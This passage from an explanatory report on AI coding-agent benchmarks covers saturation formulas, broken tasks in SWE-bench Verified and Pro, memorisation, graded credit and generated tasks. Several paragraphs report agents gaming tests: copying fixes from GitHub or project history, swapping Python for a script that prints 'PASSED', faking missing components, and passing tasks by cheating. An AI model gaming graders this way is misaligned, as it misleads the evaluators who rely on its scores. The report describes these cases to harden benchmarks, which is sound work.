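The 30–70 percent filter averaged 0.91. Picking the same number of tasks at random averaged 0.82, though an unlucky draw could go as low as 0.54. Picking the hardest tasks did worst, at 0.64. On the seven benchmarks with enough tasks in the 30–70 percent band, the filter removed between 44 and 70 percent of the tasks. It cut Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 89 tasks to 39.

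The poor result for the hardest tasks suggests that a benchmark can leave too much room for improvement. If every agent fails a benchmark, it can't rank them. An evaluator who wants a ranking should look for tasks that current agents pass about half the time.

Ndzomga acknowledges that the filter has limits. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, only four of 65 tasks fell in the band, and agreement dropped to 0.74. Identifying the tasks in the band also requires running five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and a large jump in ability can make the selection out of date. The method also preserves the agents' ranking better than their scores. Ndzomga argues that most users mainly need the ranking, since unrepresentative tasks and faulty grading already distort the scores.

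An evaluator who needs an agent's overall success rate should not rely on a sample of medium-difficulty tasks. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating More with Less* that such a sample generally gives a biased estimate, while a random sample gives an unbiased one. They got better estimates by sorting tasks into categories, such as source repository, and drawing from each in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks selected this way gave a success rate within 0.8 percentage points of the result on all 500 and cut the cost from $225 to $47.

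The filter also makes the problem of upper bounds worse. It removes every task that no agent has passed, because such tasks don't help rank agents, but METR needs those tasks for an upper bound. An evaluator can use the filtered set to rank agents but has to keep the unsolved tasks to find an upper bound.

### A formula for saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of saturation that evaluators can calculate, whereas people often judge saturation by whether the top scores look high. Under this definition, a benchmark is saturated if its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If they are indistinguishable but far from that score, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation may end when a better kind of model arrives, but a saturated benchmark leaves little room for any model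 to score higher.

The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance. A benchmark can still rank models that all beat people, as long as their scores differ. Saturation can be good news, because if the tasks and the grading are sound, it means that models can now do the work.

To measure how tightly the leaders are bunched, let s₁ be the best model's score and s₅ the fifth best's, both written as fractions, and let n be the number of tasks. Then:

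SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ n_eff], where n_eff = n^0.5

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error, roughly the size of the gap that chance alone would produce. R is the actual gap divided by SE. S converts R to a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect tie. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

Akhtar and colleagues set n_eff, the effective number of tasks, to the square root of n, where ordinary statistics would use n itself. They do this because the benchmarks they studied range from a few dozen test items to several hundred thousand. With raw n, the standard errors of the largest benchmarks would be so small that even trivial gaps would count as clear differences.

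Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and the best model scores 80 percent and the fifth best scores 78 percent. The formula for SE divides by the square root of the number of tasks, about 22.4, so SE is √[(0.16 + 0.1716) ÷ 22.4], or about 0.122. R is the gap between the two scores divided by SE, 0.02 ÷ 0.122, or about 0.16. This makes S about 0.97, which is very high saturation. Dividing by 500 instead would lower SE to about 0.026 and S to about 0.55, which is only moderate saturation.

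If two models score 60 and 30 percent on 100 tasks, the effective number of tasks is 10, SE is 0.212, R is 1.41 and S is about 0.14, which counts as low saturation. But Akhtar and colleagues also give a rule that models are statistically alike if the gap between them is no more than 1.96 × SE. Here that limit is 0.42, or 42 points, so the 30-point gap counts as a tie under this rule.

| Tasks | First and fifth scores | n used in the formula | SE | S | Alike under the 1.96 rule? |
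|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% and 78% | 22.4 | 0.122 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 500 | 80% and 78% | 500 | 0.026 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 100 | 60% and 30% | 10 | 0.212 | 0.14 | Yes |
| 100 | 60% and 30% | 100 | 0.067 | almost 0 | No |

A model that completes 60 of 100 tasks is clearly better on that benchmark than one that completes 30. The rule fails to detect this difference because the multiplier 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence only if SE is a realistic estimate of chance variation, and SE is no longer realistic once the square root replaces n. The rule also gives different results from the index across a wide range, since the rule counts any pair with S above about 0.02 as alike.

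S is therefore best for comparing benchmarks with one another, using the same convention for all of them. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root of n with n, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Anyone who wants to know whether one agent beats another should use the actual number of tasks and, if possible, compare the agents task by task.

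S also doesn't account for how close the scores are to the maximum. If the best model on the 500-task benchmark scored 22 percent and the fifth best 20, S would again be 0.97, because 0.22 × 0.78 and 0.20 × 0.80 give the same standard error as before. Yet the best model would still fail 78 percent of the tasks. S can't be used to distinguish this stagnation from saturation, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, so it is only useful alongside the scores.

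### What sixty benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues calculated S for 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly tests of language models but also some agent benchmarks. They drew candidates from 61 reports by AI developers and from widely cited papers, and had 23 researchers record each benchmark's age, size, format and method of construction. Twenty-nine of the 60 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The exact count depends on the square-root convention, but the top scores on a benchmark are often close together.

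Age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a statistical model that considered all these features together. When age was considered alone, the upward trend in S was not statistically significant. Among benchmarks released within the previous two years, 43 percent were already saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. Choosing a new benchmark therefore offers less protection against saturation than one might expect.

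Test set size was the other consistent predictor, with larger sets less saturated. This is partly built into the formula, because a larger n reduces SE and so lowers S for the same gap. But the formula reflects a real advantage, since a benchmark with more tasks can detect smaller differences between agents and so keep ranking them for longer as their scores converge.

Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that designers should not rely on secrecy alone, since models can improve at a familiar type of task without seeing the actual questions. The warning is sensible, but the sample had only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones, so the comparison could easily miss a real benefit. Private tasks also guard against contamination, meaning exposure to the answers during training, which is a reason to use them even if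 the benchmark saturates just as fast.

Several other features that seemed to protect against saturation mattered little once the study accounted for age. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Using open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no meaningful difference. Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, although this effect is hard to separate completely from age. The study's examples include ARC-AGI, which was still unsaturated at the time.

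### Ties at the top

An evaluator choosing an agent benchmark needs to know how much of its ranking order to believe. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examines this for three public rankings by sorting the agents into tiers. The best agent heads the first tier. Going down the list, each agent joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's top agent, in which case it starts a new one. The test compares agents task by task and keeps the chance of any false split at about 5 percent.

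In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were spread over 19.2 percentage points and three tiers. By September 2026, they were spread over 3.6 points and formed a single tier. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed one tier. On both benchmarks, none of the 45 pairs of agents in the top ten differed significantly. The top ten on OSWorld-Verified, where agents operate a desktop computer, formed two tiers.

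A statistical test may find no difference because it is too weak. Dong and colleagues found that theirs had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points on SWE-bench Verified. The largest gap between neighbouring agents was 1.4 points. Differences this small may be real, but 500 pass-or-fail results are too few to detect them reliably.

Each of the ten agents solves between 76 and 80 percent of SWE-bench Verified, and together they solve 91 percent, so each one fails tasks that another can solve. By the definitions above, this looks more like stagnation than saturation. It is hard to be sure, because the highest attainable score is unknown. OpenAI's audits found faulty tests in many of the tasks that models keep failing.

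Errors in grading make small gaps even less meaningful. Dong and colleagues used results from another group, which had rechecked passing solutions from the top 30 agents with stricter tests. These tests rejected 17.7 percent of the median agent's passing solutions, and the share ranged from 10.8 to 23.2 percent across agents. This variation matters because rejecting the same share for every agent would hardly have changed the order. After allowing for chance, the share still varied by about 2 percentage points between agents, whereas neighbours in the ranking are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

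Better tests helped to broadly separate the agents. The correction cut the number of top 30 agents in the first tier from 23 to five, so a buyer could narrow the choice considerably.

The correction did not produce a trustworthy order within the groups. It reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied, but when Dong and colleagues deleted the same share of passes at random, that also reversed about eight. The reversals therefore don't prove that the new order is right and the old one wrong. The order of neighbours was mostly noise to begin with, so any change of that size would have shuffled it.

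Agents in the same tier can still differ in how much text they process and how much they cost to run. Among the six tied top-ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with records of how much text their models processed, the heaviest user processed 7.3 times as much per run as the lightest. Among the four whose costs Dong and colleagues could estimate from list prices, the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. Choosing the cheapest agent in the top tier is easier to defend than choosing the one with the highest score.

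### Would a higher pass mark help?

Part of the problem comes from reducing each run to a pass or a fail. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to speed up a slow database query. The grader measures how long the new query takes, passes it if the time is below a limit, and discards the measurement. An agent whose query barely meets the limit gets the same credit as one whose query runs ten times faster.

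ALE-Bench consists of 40 problems from optimisation contests, where programs compete for the best score and a better solution is nearly always possible. The official results, which use contest scores, separate the top ten models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues regraded the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten fell into a single tier. Nearly half of all the runs had beaten the median human, but the new grading gave them no credit for how far they beat it.

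Giving partial credit to runs below the pass mark did not help, because the leaders had almost no such runs. Giving credit for how far a run exceeded the mark restored all three tiers.

Benchmark designers usually respond to saturation by making the benchmark harder. Dong and colleagues tested the effect of raising only the pass mark. They split 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, then graded both groups in several ways.

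| Grading on ALE-Bench | Tiers in top ten, earlier models | Tiers in top ten, later models | Earlier models scoring zero on every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Graded credit | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Requiring models to match the contest winner separated some of the later models, but 89 percent of the earlier ones never matched the winner on any problem. The pass mark that worked best for the earlier models could not separate the leading later ones. A pass mark distinguishes between models only when some reach it and others don't, so raising it loses information about weaker models while adding some about stronger ones.

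Giving each problem its own pass mark did not separate the top models either. Dong and colleagues set each mark where half of the earlier models would pass, which maximizes p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass. The top ten later models still tied because they had improved well beyond those marks. Six pass marks per problem did separate them, and a continuous score extends this approach by also recording differences between the marks.

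The evidence for this comes mainly from one benchmark. Dong and colleagues had to estimate release dates for 63 of the 95 later models, but the result held for the 32 with verifiable dates. Because there are only 40 problems, the evidence for at least two tiers is stronger than the evidence for exactly three.

### How graded credit works

The graded score in the table compares a run with two fixed points, a baseline and a reference, such as a weak and a strong human solution. If J is the quantity that matters, such as running time or contest score, then

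score = log(J ÷ J_base) ÷ log(J_ref ÷ J_base),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. A run also has to pass an ordinary check that the solution is valid, or it scores 0.

Suppose the original program takes 80 seconds and the expert's version takes 40. An agent that matches the expert scores 1. One that cuts the time to 20 seconds scores 2, because it has halved the original time twice, and one that reaches 10 seconds scores 3. Scores are capped at 3, so a program that takes 5 seconds also scores 3 instead of 4.

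The logarithm gives equal credit for equal proportional gains, whatever the units. Without it, a few tasks can dominate the average. On one ALE-Bench problem, contest scores spanned four orders of magnitude. Under a linear formula, 5 percent of the problems contributed 79 percent of the total. The limit of 3 prevents a similar distortion when the expert reference barely improves on the baseline, since even a modest gain would then be many times the expert's.

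To test the idea on ordinary agent tasks, Dong and colleagues reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks that measure a quantity, with four models and three attempts each. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied on passes. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, all their runs passed, but Opus's median speedup was 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for each of the other two. The measurements also drew attention to two runs by the fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that had passed by cheating. Across all 13 tasks, graded credit helped only modestly. It separated one of the three tied pairs, and that difference disappeared when the comparison used only passing runs.

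Graded credit works best when the leaders are already well past the pass mark, so it did not help on every benchmark. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, only 11 percent of runs beat the gold-medal reference. Pass-or-fail grading by medals separated the top ten into four tiers, but graded credit separated them into three because extreme values on a few tasks added noise. On SWE-fficiency, where agents speed up software, the models separated best, into five tiers, when partial credit stopped at the expert's level. Credit that continued above that level gave four tiers. In METR's data, fewer than 4 percent of runs beat the human reference, so there was little extra performance to reward.

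Many practical tasks have no suitable quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, but in none of the 30 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified or the 30 from OSWorld-Verified. A repaired program either handles the reported case correctly or it doesn't. GDPval's reports and presentations vary in quality, but no single number measures that quality. For software repair, a designer can rewrite the tasks around something measurable, as SWE-fficiency does with speed, or collect new, harder tasks. New tasks introduce problems that nobody has tested, and the ALE-Bench experiment changed only the pass mark, so it cannot show how much new tasks would help.

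## What happened when SWE-bench was replaced by harder versions?

When agents saturate a benchmark, evaluators usually replace it with a harder one. Evaluators of coding agents replaced SWE-bench with SWE-Bench Pro, which lasted less than a year. Agents scored much lower on Pro at first, but OpenAI stopped recommending it after four and a half months because about 30 percent of its tasks were broken. After Pro's makers repaired or removed the faulty tasks, the best agents passed more than 99 percent of those that remained.

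### How much of Verified was broken?

The first revision, SWE-bench Verified, was designed for fairness more than difficulty. OpenAI chose its 500 tasks from 1,699 candidates, and three developers judged each candidate. Epoch AI says there were 93 developers in total. They looked for unfair tests, vague descriptions, and tests that failed because of the computer's operating system or version of Python.

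By February 2026, Verified looked ready to be retired, since the top score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the tasks. It took 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. Another team rechecked any flaw the engineers reported.

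In 59.4 percent of these tasks, the tests or the description had serious flaws. The most common flaw was narrow tests, which accept only one way of writing a correct solution and affected 35.5 percent of the tasks. Another 18.8 percent had wide tests, which check for things that aren't in the description. The other 5.1 percent had various problems.

One task with a narrow test comes from pylint, a project that includes a program for drawing diagrams of Python code. A user filed an issue saying that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The human programmer's fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name even though the issue doesn't mention it. An agent could fix the diagrams correctly but fail because it gave its function a different name, which would stop the tests with an import error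 before they checked any diagrams.

A task from the mathematics library SymPy shows the other problem. The human fix corrected three separate faults in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees a description of only one. Models often fixed that fault but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4 percent error rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because a strong model often failed them, so the group was bound to include impossible tasks. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4 percent of all 500 tasks in Verified, but the true rate could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

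Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent. In the study with project maintainers, METR also showed them 31 changes, covering 27 issues, that the automated grader had rejected. It found a wrongly rejected change on only one issue. But the sample was small, and its three projects did not include pylint or SymPy. The maintainers also turned down about a third of the original human fixes, so they may have refused some AI-written changes that worked.

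### Had the models memorised the fixes?

OpenAI's other reason for dropping Verified was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1, which it could only have known from training.

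To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified. GPT-5 was given the human fix and 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered. All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited both when given only a task's ID, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. A separate model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

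This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much seeing them helped. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated the effect by disguising the code. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, changed the order of functions within files, and rewrote the code near the fault so that it looked different but behaved the same. Then they ran the original tests to confirm that the fault was still there and everything else still worked. An agent that could solve the original task without having seen the answer should still be able to solve the disguised version.

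| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini model lost the most, possibly because it ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered one of those models' scores by 2 points and did not lower the other two.

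Renaming could also make code harder to understand, whether or not a model has seen it before. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. To check for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model's score was the same before and after, at 19 tasks (17.27 percent). This is encouraging but weak evidence that renaming doesn't make code harder to understand. If the model had lost the same proportion of its passes as on Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and chance could hide a drop that small.

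Some of the drop also comes from losing familiarity with the code, which is a more innocent advantage than having memorised the answers. A programmer who knows Django finds the right file quickly, but would be slower if someone renamed everything. On one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised version, but submitted the same fix. The distinction hardly matters to a company whose code is private, since its agents will have neither advantage.

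Researchers had already warned about leaked answers in 2024, when a study by Aleithan and colleagues found that about a third of successful SWE-bench fixes were for issues whose text or comments contained the solution, according to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026). Some benchmarks with this problem are still in use. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screens SWE-bench Verified and Pro for tasks that its models seem to have memorised, and leaves those tasks out of its headline scores.

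Verified's ceiling turned out to be higher than the audit suggested. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6 percent, but Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent in April 2026. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had not been sure that such a score was possible. The model failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the flawed ones. We can't tell from the score whether it worked out the missing details from the style of the surrounding code or remembered them.

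### A harder benchmark with more broken tasks

When OpenAI dropped Verified on 23 February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released five months earlier, aiming to avoid Verified's weaknesses. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories. The 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale AI hoped that AI companies would keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. Another 276 tasks come from private code that Scale AI bought from start-ups.

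Pro's tasks are also bigger. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Pro leaves out small edits, and its human-written fixes average 107 lines across four files.

To prevent failures like the pylint one, people rewrote each description and added a list of requirements and the names of any functions that the tests call. GPT-5 solved 25.9 percent of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4 percent without them, though the code and tests were the same. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower score to tests that reject valid solutions, although more detailed instructions would presumably have helped the model anyway.

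Pro seemed to be a good replacement. OpenAI questioned models about its tasks too, and found less memorisation than on Verified, with no model able to recite a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also tracks progress on Pro on its public dashboard, as it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

But scores on Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Some of that rise did not come from better models. GPT-5 scored the 23.3 percent at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task, and it scored 25.9 percent at high effort under the same limits. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists it at 41.8 percent after Scale removed the cost limit and allowed 250 turns. The best score there from Scale's own runs is 61.5 percent, so the 80.3 percent comes from a different set-up as well as a different model.

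OpenAI then audited Pro as it had audited Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the flagged tasks. In one review, AI agents examined the code, ran tests and studied why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the public set. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent.

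Unlike the 59.4 percent for Verified, these are shares of the whole public set. They could still be too low, since neither review looked at tasks that the filter had passed. The flaws were of four main kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** require details of the code that the instructions never specify, as in the pylint task.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably guess.
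- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** contradict the tests or point the agent in the wrong direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from a library catalogue project, where the description asked for one space and the hidden test required two.

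Low-coverage tests make scores too high, while the other three flaws usually make them too low. The two reviews' findings differed most on low coverage. The engineers identified it as the main flaw in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the AI-assisted review.

Agents sometimes pass broken tasks. A model scoring 80.3 percent fails 144 tasks, fewer than either count of broken ones, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the lower count and 105 by the higher.

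OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). It called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, but this time it did not name a replacement.

Artificial Analysis had already removed Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, after finding that some models copied the answer from the project's history. It replaced Pro with DeepSWE, The Decoder reports. OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. After the change, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8. Anyone choosing between the two agents by overall score would have picked a different one a few days later.

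### What the repairs changed

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) released a repaired version of the public set in October 2026. It removed 89 of the 731 tasks and repaired 391 of the remaining 642. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the files that control grading, often to stop it running large numbers of unrelated tests, so the two-thirds of tasks that were removed or repaired had not necessarily all been giving wrong results.

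The repaired instructions had to mention any behaviour that a hidden test checks, without explaining how the human programmer coded it. When the tests were at fault, the team usually removed the task, because changing a test to suit the instructions would change what the task measures. AI reviewers flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking those flags. The engineers rejected some of the flags, and 43 of the 200 tasks stayed unchanged.

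When an engineer rewrote a flagged instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix tried to solve the new version. The team kept the rewrite only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than asking someone whether the instructions look clear.

One repaired task asks for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When the program can't read an application's name, the hidden test requires it to use the folder's name without its ending, so `Sample.app` becomes `Sample`. The original instructions didn't say to remove the ending, and every agent failed. After the team added that detail, all five systems in its comparison solved the task. Of 27 instruction repairs that Dan and colleagues followed up, 18 were for tasks that every earlier configuration had failed, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of the 27.

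Other changes made cheating harder. During the repairs, one leading model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them. In V2, the agent can connect only to its own model, and the project's history no longer contains the fix.

The original grader also ran on the same virtual computer the agent had used. An agent could replace Python with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without editing the project's code. V2 copies the agent's changes to a clean computer and grades them there. This caught several runs in which an agent, unable to download a missing component, had made a fake one.

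Clearer instructions raise scores by letting agents pass tasks they had been failing unfairly, while blocking shortcuts lowers scores by removing passes they had not earned. The second effect can be large. Dan and colleagues report that after a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 of its failures became passes.

V2's scores are very high even with the shortcuts closed. The table gives a selection, including results on a Hard subset of 51 tasks.

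| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Opus 5 failed four of V2's 642 tasks. Each task was solved by at least one system, so none is impossible. V2 is still useful for comparing cheaper models and for checking that an update has not broken an agent, but it has almost no room left to measure progress among the best systems.

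The Hard subset separates some systems that score similarly on the full set. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the Hard tasks and Gemini solved 30. The subset does not separate the top four systems, and each of its 51 tasks is worth about two percentage points. To build it, Dan and colleagues started with tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. This is risky because it also selects broken tasks, as OpenAI's 138 tasks showed. They had experts check the candidates, removed three, and later edited the instructions for 39 of the remaining 51.

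V2 has no protection against memorisation. Its code and fixes are public and older than the models, and blocking the network doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Nobody has published a disguised version of V2, so it is hard to say how much of the 99.4 percent would carry over to unfamiliar code.

### Generating harder tasks

Pro took its difficult tasks from finished software projects. *A Matter of TASTE*, by Keren, Calderon and colleagues, presents a way to generate difficult tasks instead. The method starts from τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and a language model plays the customer. An agent passes if the company's database ends up in the right state, for example with the correct flight cancelled.

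TASTE first generates a sequence of tool calls, such as looking up a customer, searching for flights and changing a reservation, and then has a language model write a situation that requires them. Task designers normally start with the situation and then work out which tools the agent would need. TASTE reverses this order to cover combinations of tools that a human author might never think of.

Most random sequences make no sense, so TASTE learns which ones are plausible. It chooses each tool based on the two before it. Leaving aside some adjustments made during training, the probability of choosing a tool is proportional to

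S⁺ ÷ (S⁻)^λ,

where S⁺ is how often that tool follows the previous two in sequences that a language model has judged plausible, S⁻ is the same frequency in sequences judged implausible, and λ controls how much the bad examples count. Changing a reservation after cancelling it appears mostly in bad examples, so its S⁻ is high and TASTE rarely generates it. In the airline setting, this raised the share of sequences judged plausible from 6.7 percent, when choosing tools at random, to 86.7 percent.

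TASTE then groups similar sequences and builds a task from a typical member of each group. Finally, it makes the tasks harder by making the customer vaguer or less cooperative and by adding misleading records to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no seats left. Generating all 278 tasks cost $725.

The next table compares pass rates on one try, with Gemini 3 Flash simulating the customer. The first figure in each cell is for a corrected version of the original τ²-Bench tasks, and the second is for the new tasks.

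| Agent's model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% → 41% | 47% → 47% | 53% → 48% |

The new tasks also show differences between models that the old ones did not. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied at 72 percent on the airline tasks, but were 30 points apart on the new ones. Gemini models wrote the tasks and made them harder, so tasks from a different model might not produce the same gap.

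The paper's summary describes a larger drop for Gemini 3 Flash, from 82–94 percent to 28–61 percent. The 28 percent is the share of airline tasks the agent passed on all three tries, while the 82 percent is for one try. With the same customer model, the one-try score fell from 82 to 56 percent and the three-try score from 68 to 28 percent.

These drops are only meaningful if the generated tasks are sound. TASTE checks each task by giving an agent a scrambled list of the correct tool calls with some details missing, and keeps the task if the agent can solve it with that help. *A Matter of TASTE* tests this check on existing tasks, some with known faults, and reports that 100 percent of the accepted airline tasks and 97 percent of the accepted retail tasks were valid. The retail figure is high partly because only nine of the 86 retail tasks were faulty to begin with. The reported figures imply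 that the check accepted about two of those nine, so it would let through many more bad tasks if a generator produced them often.

Better evidence comes from the 15 new tasks that no agent solved. Keren and the rest of the TASTE team read all of them and found that every task was valid and that the agents had made the mistakes. By contrast, when OpenAI reviewed the tasks that models failed most on SWE-bench Verified, it found flaws in more than half. The TASTE team was checking its own work, but 15 tasks is few enough for an outsider to repeat the check in a day or two.

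### What a low score can mean

Suppose that a share b of a benchmark's tasks is broken so that nobody can pass them, and that an agent passes a share a of the sound ones. Then the share of its failures that come from broken tasks is

b ÷ [b + (1 − b)(1 − a)].

Broken tasks cause a larger share of an agent's failures as the agent improves. If b is 16 percent, roughly the share of Verified in which OpenAI found flaws, an agent that passes 30 percent of the sound tasks scores about 25 percent overall, and broken tasks cause 21 percent of its failures. If it passes 95 percent of the sound tasks, it scores about 80 percent overall, and broken tasks cause 79 percent of its failures.

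The formula exaggerates the effect because some broken tasks can still be passed, as the scores on Verified and Pro showed. It still explains why Pro looked sound when models scored 23 percent and why its faults mattered so much at 80 percent. A benchmark's apparent room for improvement is least trustworthy when the leading agents' scores have been stuck at the same level for months.

A very low score can also overstate how much room for improvement a benchmark offers. GPT-5 scored 8.4 percent on SWE-bench Pro without the added requirements, but much of the shortfall came from instructions that did not match the tests.

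*SWE-Marathon* (2026) is a newer benchmark that an evaluator might turn to next. It has 20 very long software tasks, and the leading agents at its release in June 2026 solved fewer than 30 percent of them. Its designers had reviewers try to cheat the tests before release, which was sensible given that agents tried to cheat in 13.8 percent of runs. But resistance to cheating does not show that the tests accept every correct solution. Checking this would require programmers to solve the tasks from the instructions alone, as the Pro V2 team had them do. That is slow for tasks of this length but possible when there are only 20.

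## Why should a benchmark require browsing and tool use?

SWE-bench and its successors give the agent an issue and a copy of the code, which is nearly everything it needs. Much other work requires finding information first. Someone booking a hotel or checking a competitor's prices has to search for it, act on it, notice when something has gone wrong, and switch between a browser, a spreadsheet and a calculator. Question answering tests very little of this, because a model can often answer from what it learned in training.

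*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of questions for general AI assistants, shows how much difference tools can make. People answered its 466 questions correctly 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 got about 4 percent right on its own and 15 percent with plugins, which let it search the web, open files and run code.

The researchers picked the model's plugins for each question by hand, though. AutoGPT, a harness in which GPT-4 chose its own tools, got only about 5 percent. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's settings were partly to blame, but the result suggests that an agent needs to know when to use which tool, as well as having the tools. Only a benchmark that requires tools can test that.

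### A question that takes eight steps

One GAIA question asks how many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial on the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients. The trial ran from January to May 2018, and the answer has to come from the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The person who wrote the question recorded how to answer it:

1. Search Google for "nih".
2. Open the top result, the NIH's own site.
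3. Search that site for "h pylori acne".
4. Open the "More" menu and choose "Clinical Trials".
5. Open the result about *H. pylori* and acne.
6. Check that the dates match.
7. Switch to the tabular view.
8. Scroll down to "Actual Enrollment" and note the number, which is 90.

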